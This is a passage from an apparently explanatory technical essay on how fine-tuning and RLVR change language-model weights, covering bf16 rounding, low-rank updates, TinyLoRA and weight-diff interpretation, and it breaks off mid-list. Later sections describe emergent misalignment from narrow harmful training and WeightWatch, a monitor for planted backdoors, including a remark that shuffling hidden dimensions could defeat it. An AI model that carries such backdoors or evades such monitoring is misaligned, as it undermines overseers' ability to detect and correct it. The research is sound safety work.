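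To test whether the pretrained structure causes the pattern, Zhu and colleagues scrambled it in two layers of a 4B model without changing what the model computes. They rotated the vectors inside each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and undid the rotation in the next matrix. In one of the two layers, they also shuffled the heads. After RLVR, the changed positions in those two layers overlapped with those from the original run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap in the other layers stayed high.

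They call this strong causal evidence, but the scrambling also changes what each position represents. Swapping heads moves their weights to new positions, so the positions of the changed weights would stop matching even if training changed exactly the same weights. Rotation replaces each weight with a mixture of several, which also alters which entries are small enough for a change to register in bf16. The experiment shows that the pattern depends on how the model's numbers are laid out, but not that training avoids sensitive directions.

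Another test restricted which weights RLVR could change in a 1.5B model. "Principal" weights are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the original matrix. Scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights free to change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
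| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random choice | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

The order fits the theory and is the same at both points for the two halves of the model. The differences are small, though, and the choice the theory recommends beat a random choice of the same size by only 0.9 and 1.5 points. Rounding could again explain the result instead. Principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need many steps before their bf16 values change, so a model that can change only those weights should learn slowly. The KL divergence from the original model did grow slowly in that run. Repeating the test with answers from an fp32 copy would distinguish between the two explanations.

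Experiments with low-rank adapters provide some independent support. PiSSA, an adapter that starts from the principal directions of the original matrix, gave no clear benefit over an ordinary adapter in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and training with it often collapsed at higher learning rates.

### One training step at full precision

If the master copy changes at every step and the bf16 copy hardly does, the two copies might behave differently. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) measured this difference. They trained small Qwen3 models, mostly the one with 1.7 billion weights, on puzzles where the model must work out from islanders' statements which of them always tell the truth and which always lie.

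In Gao and Gao's standard set-up, each training step used 24 prompts with eight answers each. They took a single step at a learning rate of 0.000001 and tested the model on 64 puzzles. When the model ran in fp32, without any rounding, accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.84 (from about 11 puzzles to about 54). When it ran from the rounded bf16 copy, accuracy was 0.19 and stayed there for three steps in a row. The difference between 0.17 and 0.19 is one puzzle. With only 64 puzzles, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.05, so chance in the choice of puzzles cannot explain a rise of 0.67, though the result comes from one experiment on one kind of puzzle.

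Rounding had removed nearly all of the update. By the arithmetic above, a step of 0.000001 can change a bf16 weight only if the weight is smaller than about 0.0005. Over a full run, each step changed 0.4 to 0.5% of the bf16 weights.

If each of the 1.7 billion weights moves by 0.000001, the length of the whole change is only about 0.04. By comparison, a 7B model in the noise experiments described earlier kept its safety score after a random change of length 251.

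The score of 0.84 is the share of puzzles whose final answer matched the reference. A model that reasoned correctly could still fail a puzzle if it didn't put its conclusion inside a special box, in the prescribed wording, or didn't finish within the standard limit of 2,048 tokens. One step could plausibly have taught the model to box its answer or to stop reasoning sooner, so the score doesn't show that the model learned logic in that step.

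Gao and Gao do not break the gain down, but many of the model's early failures may have had little to do with logic. Their sample puzzle has two islanders and therefore four possible answers. If the others are similar, random guessing would score about 0.25, which is more than the model's starting score of 0.17. On another task, guessing the rule behind a list of numbers, the same kind of training soon produced answers that contained only the box. That change lowered the final score, but it shows how readily these updates alter the form of an answer. RandOpt's gain on school mathematics came mostly from fixing the format of answers.

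Whatever the gain consists of, the change in behaviour was large, and changes of one millionth per weight produced it.

### Why larger rounding errors do less

Rounding a trained fp32 model to bf16 changes a weight of 0.02 by up to 0.00006, which is 60 times as much as the training step did. Developers do this routinely, and the model usually behaves almost as before because the rounding errors are unrelated to each other and their effects mostly cancel.

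A typical rounding error for a weight of 0.02 is about 0.000035. By the square-root rule, changing each of 1.7 billion weights by just 0.000001, with all the effects having the same sign, could move an output up to about 1,200 times as far as independent rounding errors of 0.000035. The true factor is lower because some weights affect the output much more than others.

Gao and Gao's main experiments test this idea more directly by replacing ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. A master weight three quarters of the way from one bf16 value to the next has a three-in-four chance of rounding up. The error for a single weight can be almost twice as large as under ordinary rounding, but it averages to zero over repeated roundings.

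Gao and Gao then compared the log-probabilities that the master copy and the bf16 copy gave to the same tokens. Under stochastic rounding, the average difference stayed near 0.01. Under ordinary rounding, it grew to between 0.10 and 0.16 on mathematics and about 0.45 on the island puzzles. Ordinary rounding makes smaller errors, but they had a larger effect because they repeatedly held the same weights back from moving in the direction of training. Gao and Gao estimate that the bf16 copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master.

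The lag from ordinary rounding slows learning but does not prevent it, since consistent movements eventually carry a weight past the midpoint between two rounded values. On the island puzzles, the 1.7B model needed about 40 more steps to reach an accuracy of 0.97 with ordinary rounding than with stochastic rounding. Across 25 pairs of runs, the stochastic version finished more than a point ahead in 18, roughly level in six and behind in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points. It finished behind on the list task, where the lag had kept the model with ordinary rounding from settling on bare answers too early. The stochastic method also computes the training loss on the rounded copy of the weights, and runs without this step collapsed.

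The master copy can also degrade unnoticed, because ordinary RLVR tests only the rounded copy. Gao and Gao saved the master weights from a coding run and converted them to two 16-bit formats. The bf16 version solved 58.5% of the test problems. The fp16 version, which keeps more of the master's digits, solved 16.5% and wrote answers about five times as long. No weight differed between the two versions by much more than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values, and half that gap is at most about 0.4% of the weight's size. Rounding to bf16 improved the model here by erasing a small, coordinated drift in the master weights.

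### One strong direction in each update

Updates from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also have a structure that can't be seen by counting changed weights. Cai and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split the update to each weight matrix into rank-one components. They kept only the strongest component, scaled it up to the Frobenius norm of the full update, and added it to the original weights. On reasoning tests, the resulting models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and distillation (training on another model's answers) needed many more components.

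The 99% figure is a ratio of accuracies, although Cai and colleagues also describe it as the share of the gain. If training raises a score from 75% to 80%, a model with 99% of the final accuracy scores 79.2%, so it achieves only 84% of the gain.

The enlargement matters more. The rank-one version is enlarged by the square root of the update's stable rank, so for an update with a stable rank of 100, it moves the weights ten times as far in the strongest direction as training did. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, report that the weaker components together account for nearly all of the update's size, and that the strongest one would be too small to take effect without enlargement.

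The experiments show that a large enough change along one direction is sufficient for most of the gain in reasoning, but not that this direction produced the gain during training. Cai and colleagues found that several of the other strong components also improved reasoning when tested alone. The components may all affect the model's behaviour in the same way, in which case a large change along one can replace smaller changes along many.

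Ye and colleagues checked what else changes when only the enlarged component remains. The table shows scores for the fully trained model, then for the rank-one version.

| Model | Following instructions | General knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
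| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

Most scores fell by three to seven points. The main exception is the Llama model, whose training had also included SFT. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker components preserve abilities other than reasoning. But the enlarged component could equally have damaged those abilities by going too far in one direction, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

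In another experiment, they discarded all but the strongest component every ten steps during training. The models earned clearly lower rewards on their training problems than under ordinary RLVR, but their test accuracy was only slightly lower. Some of what the weaker components add therefore seems specific to the training problems. The models' safety scores fell here too.

A dominant direction may seem to contradict the claim that RLVR learns "off the principals", but the two results refer to different matrices. Zhu and colleagues ask whether the update lies along the strongest directions of the original weights. Cai and Ye and their colleagues ask whether the update has a strong direction of its own. Suppose the original matrix and its update are

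$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The update has rank one, so its leading direction accounts for all of it. That direction is the weaker of the two in the original matrix, so the update is entirely off-principal and the matrix's strongest stretch remains exactly 10.

The nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues measured is also consistent with one direction dominating the update. Adding 0.0001 to the top-left entry of this update would raise its ordinary rank from one to two but leave its stable rank at almost exactly one. Rounding makes many such small changes in a large matrix, so the ordinary rank of a stored update is close to the maximum whether or not one direction dominates.

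## Changing behaviour with a handful of trained parameters

Reinforcement learning can also work when it is restricted from the start to adjusting a few numbers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and report that its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 76% to 91%.

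An update can be small because training adjusts few parameters, because few weights change, or because the weights move a short total distance. None of these implies the others. Removing a super weight changes one weight by its entire value. Ordinary RLVR trains every weight but moves the network a short distance, and rounding hides most of the movement. Random noise can move every weight a long way without any training. Training the 13 parameters above changes billions of weights because each parameter controls a fixed pattern of changes across whole matrices.

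### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the standard kind of low-rank adapter, keeps the original matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ is $m$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $n$, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. Training adjusts $r(m+n)$ numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 1, that is 8,192 numbers, but the product $BA$ can change all 16.8 million weights. A language model has hundreds of such matrices, so even rank-1 adapters for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 have about 3 million parameters in total. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original.

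LoRA-XS needs far fewer because it takes its directions from $W$ itself. It finds the $r$ input directions that $W$ stretches most, $v_1$ to $v_r$, the output directions they map to, $u_1$ to $u_r$, and the corresponding singular values $\sigma_a$. It then trains only an $r$ by $r$ table $R$ that recombines them:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{a,b} \sigma_a R_{ab}\, u_a v_b^\top.$$

At rank 2, the table has four entries, however large the matrix is.

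Morris and colleagues' TinyLoRA replaces $R$ with a weighted sum of fixed random tables, $R = \sum_i t_i P_i$, and trains only the numbers $t_i$. Many matrices can share the same $t_i$. With a single trained number $t$, the update to each matrix is $tD$, where $D$ is a fixed, full-sized matrix, so adjusting $t$ moves all the weights in fixed proportions.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 blocks with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 in total. The experiments include adapters with 13, 49 and 196 parameters, which is consistent with training one parameter per group of 16 matrices, per group of four and per matrix, respectively.

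Training only a few parameters does not guarantee that the weights move a short distance. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) retested TinyLoRA on ten models and also set its parameters by Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the scores of earlier trials to choose the next one. In their one-parameter searches on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, $t$ ended at about 0.04. By the formula above, each matrix typically changes by about 6% of the size of its two strongest components. If the matrix has a stable rank of 100, this is 0.6 to 0.9% of its Frobenius norm. Shiromani measured changes of only 0.06 to 0.15% over whole reinforcement-learning runs that trained every weight.

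### Two baselines for one model

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. They used GRPO, a common RLVR method that compares several responses to the same problem. The model went through the set three times, writing four responses per problem, and a response earned a reward only if its final answer exactly matched the correct one. For each adapter size, the researchers tried seven learning rates and kept the best, averaging over three runs.

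Training a single parameter raised accuracy by about 4 points, training 13 raised it to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. These gains are measured from a baseline of 76%, the untrained model's accuracy according to the paper's text, but the paper's results table lists 88.2% for what should be the same model on the same benchmark.

The table's caption explains most of the discrepancy. It cites *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) as the source of the untrained and fully trained rows, and that study applied reinforcement learning to base models, which have had no instruction training. The 88.2% is therefore probably for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, although the table labels it Instruct. Greedy scores that Kulkarni and colleagues measured for both versions support this reading.

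| Benchmark | "Untrained" row in the TinyLoRA table | Base version, retested | Instruct version, retested | Instruct with 13 trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2% | 88.0% | 91.7% | 91.8% |
| MATH-500 | 64.6% | 64.0% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 28.6% | 36.8% | 36.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 16.0% |
| Minerva Math | 25.7% | 32.7% | 41.2% | 27.1% |

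The "untrained" row closely matches the base version on every benchmark except Minerva Math, where grading differences may affect the comparison. Qwen's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) also gives the Instruct version 75.5% on MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 was sampled.

The choice of baseline matters most for the harder benchmarks, for which the researchers trained on 8,523 difficult problems. In the published results, training 13 parameters raised the average of the six scores from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%, or 87% of the gain from full training. The retested Instruct model averages 51.4% with no further training. Against that baseline, training 13 parameters gives no improvement, and training 196 adds about two points. This comparison is rough because the two evaluations used different prompts, graders and length limits, but most of the published gain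 probably reflects the difference between the base and Instruct versions.

Morris and colleagues do not explain how they measured the 76%. As with RandOpt, better-formatted answers could account for much of the rise from 76% to 91%. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained up to 16 parameters of the Instruct model with GRPO, its GSM8K accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points. This is not an exact replication, because they trained on harder problems instead of GSM8K. The gain from 13 parameters is 15 points under the original scoring, but close to zero relative to the retested Instruct model.

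### Why supervised fine-tuning needs more parameters

With 13 trained parameters, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached 83% on GSM8K, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. With 120, SFT reached 84% and reinforcement learning 95%. SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of a worked solution, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. In reinforcement learning, information about the task comes only from the rewards. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so four answers to a problem supply at most four bits. Random features of the answers are equally likely in right and wrong ones, so their effects cancel over many samples.

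This account is plausible, but the experiment does not separate it from the effect of who wrote the training solutions. The SFT runs used solutions the model had not written, while the reinforcement-learning runs used its own answers. The researchers note that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently. Mukherjee and colleagues found that such training leaves most stored weights unchanged, which gives some reason to expect this.

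### Which parameters to train

In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) kept the number of trained parameters fixed and varied their positions. They started from ordinary LoRA adapters, froze $A$ at its random values, and trained only a small subset of the entries of $B$. Each entry of $B$ affects a single row of the weight matrix, so it changes far fewer weights than a TinyLoRA parameter does.

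They chose the entries either at random or by a score computed before training from the gradients of a few dozen examples. One score was the size of the average gradient, which is large only if the gradients from different examples push the entry in the same direction. The other was the average squared gradient, which can also be large when they push it in opposite directions.

With SFT on general instructions, the choice of entries hardly mattered. In Qwen2.5-7B, training random entries gave an average of 71.1% over seven benchmarks, and training entries chosen by the two scores gave 71.4% and 71.5%. With GRPO, the choice often determined whether the model improved at all. The table gives the accuracy of models with 10,000 or 50,000 trained entries, and its fourth column shows the result for the better of the two scores.

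| Model and benchmark | Before training | Random entries | Chosen entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 79.3% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 53.6% | 55.2% | 76.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 43.6% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 50.8% |

The likely reason is that changes add up or cancel over time, just as they do across weights. Under SFT, gradients at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.85, so almost every entry kept moving in the same direction. Under GRPO the similarity was about zero, so most entries moved back and forth and only a few were pushed consistently in one direction.

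Random entries do not always fail. In the last row of the table, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained nearly as much from them as from full LoRA. Kulkarni and colleagues measured 56.3% for the untrained Qwen model in the first row with greedy decoding, so much of its rise from 9.5% may be a change in how the model presents its answers.

Sehanobish and Lovering also plotted the length of the trained part of $B$ against the change in the model's predictions. For 100 mathematics problems, they compared the 25 most probable tokens at each position before and after training, dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. Random entries moved about as far as the chosen ones but left the predictions almost unchanged. The chosen entries changed the predictions more per unit of length than full LoRA did. The comparison is fair because $A$ is random and fixed, so equal lengths of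 $B$ should produce roughly equal changes in the weights.

Most of the entries selected by the average-gradient score were in the first five layers, but the predictions read from later layers changed most. A small change in the early layers can evidently grow as it passes through the network.

### Does a small update select an existing ability?

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that the trained parameters change only the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer.

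This idea builds on research into intrinsic dimension. In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues proposed training a network only within a random low-dimensional slice through its starting weights, then finding the slice with the fewest dimensions that still gives good performance. Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the method to language models and, according to Sehanobish and Lovering's summary, found that a few hundred dimensions were enough for fine-tuning. Sehanobish and Lovering also cite Donoway and colleagues, who recovered half of a performance gap by training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters.

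The required dimension depends on the training text as well as the model. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) trained Gemma models on GSM8K with 20 or 30 adapter sizes for each style of written reasoning, and linked the more effective styles to a lower intrinsic dimension. A low dimension means that a short list of numbers can specify the change from the starting model, but it does not show that the model had the ability before training.

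Testing the untrained model in more than one way gives better evidence of what training changed. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.0% on GSM8K with greedy decoding but only 64.9% when they sampled its answers at a temperature of 1. Training 256 parameters with GRPO raised the sampled score by 15.6 points and the greedy score by 0.2. On MATH-500, the sampled score rose by 16.9 points and the greedy score by 3.1. The model mostly became more reliable on problems it could often solve already, and lowering the temperature would probably have achieved some of that without training.

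The search found a two-parameter change that, with greedy decoding, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's GSM8K score from 41.5% to 68.8%, partly by stopping the model from repeating itself at the end of its answers.

Sehanobish and Lovering tested models trained from Qwen2.5-3B on 40 competition problems, giving each model 64 attempts per problem. The model with randomly placed trained parameters had barely improved on the original, yet it solved 35 of the problems at least once. The model with chosen parameters solved all 40 at least once. Some of these successes could be lucky guesses, since the answers are short numbers and each model had 64 tries.

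Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, a tiny update could be bringing out partly memorised material instead of a general ability to reason. All their tests were in mathematics, so the result may not carry over to other subjects.

An existing ability is also not enough. Llama 3.1-8B scored 43.9% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 14.5% with sampling, so it too had room to become more reliable. Yet when Kulkarni and colleagues trained four parameters, its sampled score rose by only 1.4 points. The adapter's fixed directions must also happen to be ones that make the ability more reliable, and in Llama they apparently were not.

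### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The explanation should also apply to unwanted behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful example starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this by training models to write code with security flaws that were not pointed out in the examples.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA adapters of different ranks. For each rank, they sampled 800 answers to eight general questions unrelated to code, and another model judged which answers were coherent but misaligned.

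| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Training all the weights on the same examples gave 0.3% misaligned answers. The adapter with the least freedom therefore produced the most general misbehaviour, while the rank-64 adapter came closer to learning just the task. (A rank-one adapter for a model of this size still has millions of parameters, so it is small only in comparison with the model.)

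Drake and Eberstadt propose that a low-rank adapter lacks the capacity to learn the coding habit separately, so training instead uses a general direction that the model already has. They found such a direction by subtracting the model's average internal values during aligned answers from those during misaligned ones. This direction already separated the two kinds of answer in the base model. Rank-one training moved the internal values towards it, higher-rank training moved them less, and full training moved them slightly away. When the direction was added to a model without the harmful training, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

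The size of the update does not explain the difference between LoRA and full training. When full training was penalised for moving the weights far from their starting values, misaligned answers stayed at or below about 1%, even when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning to write insecure code. Each penalty strength was tested only once.

The explanation has limits, because a low-rank update is neither sufficient nor necessary for the effect. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, misaligned answers stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Training all the weights on bad medical advice, by contrast, produced about 22% misaligned answers in the 32B model and 24% in the 7B model. In the 32B model, restoring more of that update's directions brought back more of the misbehaviour, so no single direction accounted for it.

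Pushing the 7B model away from its misalignment direction during the medical training raised the rate of misaligned answers to about 50%. Training probably compensated for the push, and the compensation remained when the push stopped. A direction that already exists can therefore contribute to a new behaviour even if pushing the model away from it during training doesn't prevent that behaviour.

### What would count against the explanation

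If "existing ability" means anything a small update can bring out, no experiment could disprove the claim that small updates bring out existing abilities. A fair test requires measuring what the model can do before the update, using different prompts and many sampled answers. If a tiny update then taught the model to solve kinds of problem it had never solved in thousands of attempts, that would be evidence against the claim.

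Invented facts offer a cleaner test because the model's existing abilities can't supply them. Suppose researchers make up a list of people and give each a random birthday. Each birthday carries about 8.5 bits of information, and 13 numbers in bf16 hold 208 bits, so 13 trained parameters could store at most about 24 birthdays. If the model reliably learned even 20 with only those parameters trained, they would be storing new information, not just selecting old abilities. If the tiny adapter failed but a larger one easily learned the list from the same examples, that would support the explanation.

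None of the TinyLoRA or placement experiments described here included such a test. The closest evidence comes from Tang and Yang, who found that models trained on their own answers learned new combinations of known facts much better than new facts. However, Tang and Yang did not restrict the number of trained parameters.

The storage limit applies only to updates with few trained parameters. An ordinary fine-tuning run that moves each of 7 billion weights by a millionth also makes a small change, but it can store new information in billions of numbers.

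## What trained weights can and cannot tell a reader

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model sees only its final weights. These mostly reflect the weights the model had before fine-tuning, and their sizes depend partly on choices that don't affect the model's outputs.

### Subtracting the start

A network trained from random weights keeps much of that randomness. In 2020, Jesus and colleagues found that the weights of small networks with two hidden layers remained close to their random starting values after successful training.

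Summary statistics of the weights can hide the effect of training. In the 4,096-wide example from earlier, a rank-one update with a spectral norm of 1 changed the layer's response to an aligned input by 100%. Yet the trained matrix has a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the original, and a histogram of its weights looks the same as before.

The singular values of the trained matrix are hardly more informative. The largest singular value of the random starting matrix is about 2. Suppose training adds a rank-one update with spectral norm $s$, in directions unrelated to the starting matrix. A standard result in random-matrix theory is that the largest singular value stays at about 2 if $s$ is at most 1, and otherwise becomes about $s + 1/s$. An update with a norm of 1 therefore doesn't noticeably change the largest singular value, and one with a norm of 1.5 raises it only to about 2.17. Subtracting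 the starting matrix from the trained matrix leaves only the update.

The final weights of a fine-tuned model mostly show the results of pretraining. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) interpreted the attention weights of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They split the weight matrices into singular vectors and matched each vector with a few phrases. One vector matched shades of red and another winter scenes. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes the strength of existing features, so a reader still has to compare the weights before and after fine-tuning to see what it did.

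If two files both store a model's weights in bf16, subtracting one from the other gives only the changes that survived rounding. If the model went through several training stages, subtracting an early version from the final one gives the combined change from all of them.

### Different weights, same function

Weight sizes also depend on arbitrary scaling. With ReLU, the nonlinear step that replaces negatives with zero, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the output by 10. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 therefore leaves the function unchanged:

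$$\tfrac{1}{10} W_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(10\, W_1 x) = W_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x).$$

A hidden unit with input weights 0.3 and 0.1 turns the input (1, 2) into 0.5, and an output weight of 2 turns that into 1. Multiplying the input weights by 10 and dividing the output weight by 10 gives weights of 3, 1 and 0.2. The hidden value is then 5, but the output is still 1. If the first layer also adds constants, they must be multiplied by 10 too.

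If both matrices start with a Frobenius norm of 50, the first moves by 450 and the second by 45. The two sets of weights are then about 452 apart, or 6.4 times the norm of the original weights, yet every output is the same.

Language models also allow weight changes that leave the output the same. Many have feed-forward layers that multiply the result of an "up" projection by a gate and send the product through a "down" projection. Multiplying the up projection's weights by 10 and dividing the down projection's weights by 10 doesn't change the output. Neither does reordering the hidden units, as long as the next matrix is reordered to match.

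Rescaling does affect further training. In the ReLU example, the first layer's weights become 10 times larger and their gradient 10 times smaller, so a step of plain gradient descent changes those weights by a percentage 100 times smaller than before. The percentage change in the second layer's weights becomes 100 times larger. The product of a weight and its gradient stays the same, which is an advantage of importance scores that use this product, such as WAG.

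Ordinary fine-tuning does not rescale or reorder a model, so subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones normally works. But someone could rescale or reorder the model to hide a change. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) acknowledge in *Watch the Weights* that shuffling a model's hidden dimensions would defeat their monitoring method, but say the shuffle would be detectable from the weight distance. Two unrelated matrices with the same Frobenius norm differ by about 141% of that norm, far more than fine-tuning usually produces.

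### Do the largest changes matter most?

One way to test whether the largest entries in an update account for its effect is to copy only those entries into the original model. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, using models they had trained to judge their own knowledge. The models answered trivia questions and, in separate conversations, said whether they knew the answers. The score compares how often a model claims to know the answer when it is right with how often it does so when it is wrong. A score of 0 is chance level, and 1 is moderate.

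| Qwen2.5 model | Original | Largest 10% of changes | All changes | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 75% |
| 3B | 0.29 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 78% |
| 7B | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 83% |

When Park and colleagues copied the smallest changes first, the score hardly moved until they had copied 60% of them, and it rose steeply only when they copied the largest 30%. They suggest that the model may contain a specialised subnetwork for judging its own knowledge.

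Large changes mattered more in this experiment, but that does not mean they form a special part of the network. The models were trained by evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to many copies of a model, scores the copies, and moves the weights by an average of the noise weighted by score. The resulting changes should be roughly normally distributed. In a normal distribution, the largest 10% of changes account for 44% of the sum of squares, and the smallest 60% for only 13%. If the score's sensitivity to each weight is, on average, proportional to the change in that weight, the first-order formula gives the same shares of the effect. The measured 75% is higher, but the score also levels off as more changes are included. In the 1.5B model, the largest 40% of changes worked as well as all of them.

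The size of a weight change is a less reliable guide to its effect when comparing different kinds of matrices. In *Understanding Affective Adaptation in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models fine-tuned for tasks such as recognising emotions. Feed-forward matrices generally changed more than attention matrices, partly because the Frobenius norm also grows with the number of entries. In two models, the researchers removed the update to one type of matrix throughout the network, replaced it with random values, or reversed its sign. The table shows how many points the average score changed from its starting value, which was 76.3 for AffectGPT and 71.8 for OneEmo.

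| Update | AffectGPT, removed | AffectGPT, random | AffectGPT, reversed | OneEmo, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query | −8.1 | −8.6 | −11.1 | −1.9 |
| Attention: value | −7.2 | −7.1 | −7.3 | +0.7 |
| Feed-forward: gate | −10.6 | −10.1 | −20.3 | −5.5 |
| Feed-forward: up | −7.3 | −7.4 | −9.3 | −0.2 |
| Feed-forward: down | −7.3 | −6.7 | −8.0 | −0.5 |

In AffectGPT, the size of a weight update only partly indicated its importance. The gate matrices changed most during training and also mattered most. But removing the query update did more damage than removing the up or down update, even though feed-forward matrices generally changed more. Random values worked about as badly as no update, so the benefit came from the particular pattern of changes.

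These tests show which parts the finished model relies on, but they don't show that the ability had to be there. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the gate, only the up or only the down matrices, all three versions performed about equally well. The gate became more important only when they trained all three together.

### Choosing weights by their effect

Weight patching selects parts of an update by their effect instead of their size. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired pretrained Llama models with their instruction-tuned versions. They copied the tuned weights of a single attention head or feed-forward neuron into the pretrained model and measured how much its internal values moved towards the tuned model's.

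To measure this, they averaged the difference between the tuned model's internal values with and without an instruction, such as one to write in capital letters. This gave a direction for "following the instruction". A component scored 1 if copying its weights closed the whole gap between the two models along this direction, and 0 if it closed none. The method worked for only six types of instruction, because the directions for the others were too weak.

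The researchers compared weight patching, which copies a component's weights from the tuned model into the pretrained model, with activation patching, which copies only the component's output. For the capital-letters instruction, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching picked out neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged the tuned model, but copying their weights into the pretrained model had much less effect than copying the neurons' weights. The heads probably pass on a signal that the early neurons create. A component can therefore be essential to a new behaviour even if training changed it very little.

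Copying the highest-scoring 5% of head and neuron weights restored a substantial part of the tuned models' ability to follow the six kinds of instruction. Unlike the top 10% in Park and colleagues' experiment, these weights were selected by their effect on the behaviour, so the result does not show whether they had changed most.

Testing every neuron separately took about 20 days of computing for a 13-billion-weight model. Sun and colleagues also tried the first-order formula as a shortcut, which took 28 seconds. In a 3-billion-weight model, 80% of the top 1,000 neurons found by the shortcut were also in the exact test's top 1,000, but in the 13-billion-weight model only 49% were. The shortcut is good enough for finding candidates, which then need an exact test.

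### Monitoring the main directions of an update

The methods described so far start from a known behaviour. An auditor often doesn't know what to look for, especially if someone has planted a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, needs the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, but not the fine-tuning data.

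It uses the update's singular value decomposition, $\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, where $v_i$ is an input direction, $u_i$ the matching output direction and $\sigma_i$ the strength of the response. Because training on a single example leaves just one such pair, a behaviour that many examples share should leave a few strong pairs. The method then works as follows:

1. In each layer, subtract the starting weights from the two matrices that write to the model's main stream of internal values: the attention output matrix and the down projection.
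2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions $u_i$ from each, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the model. For every direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the internal values at any token.
4. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

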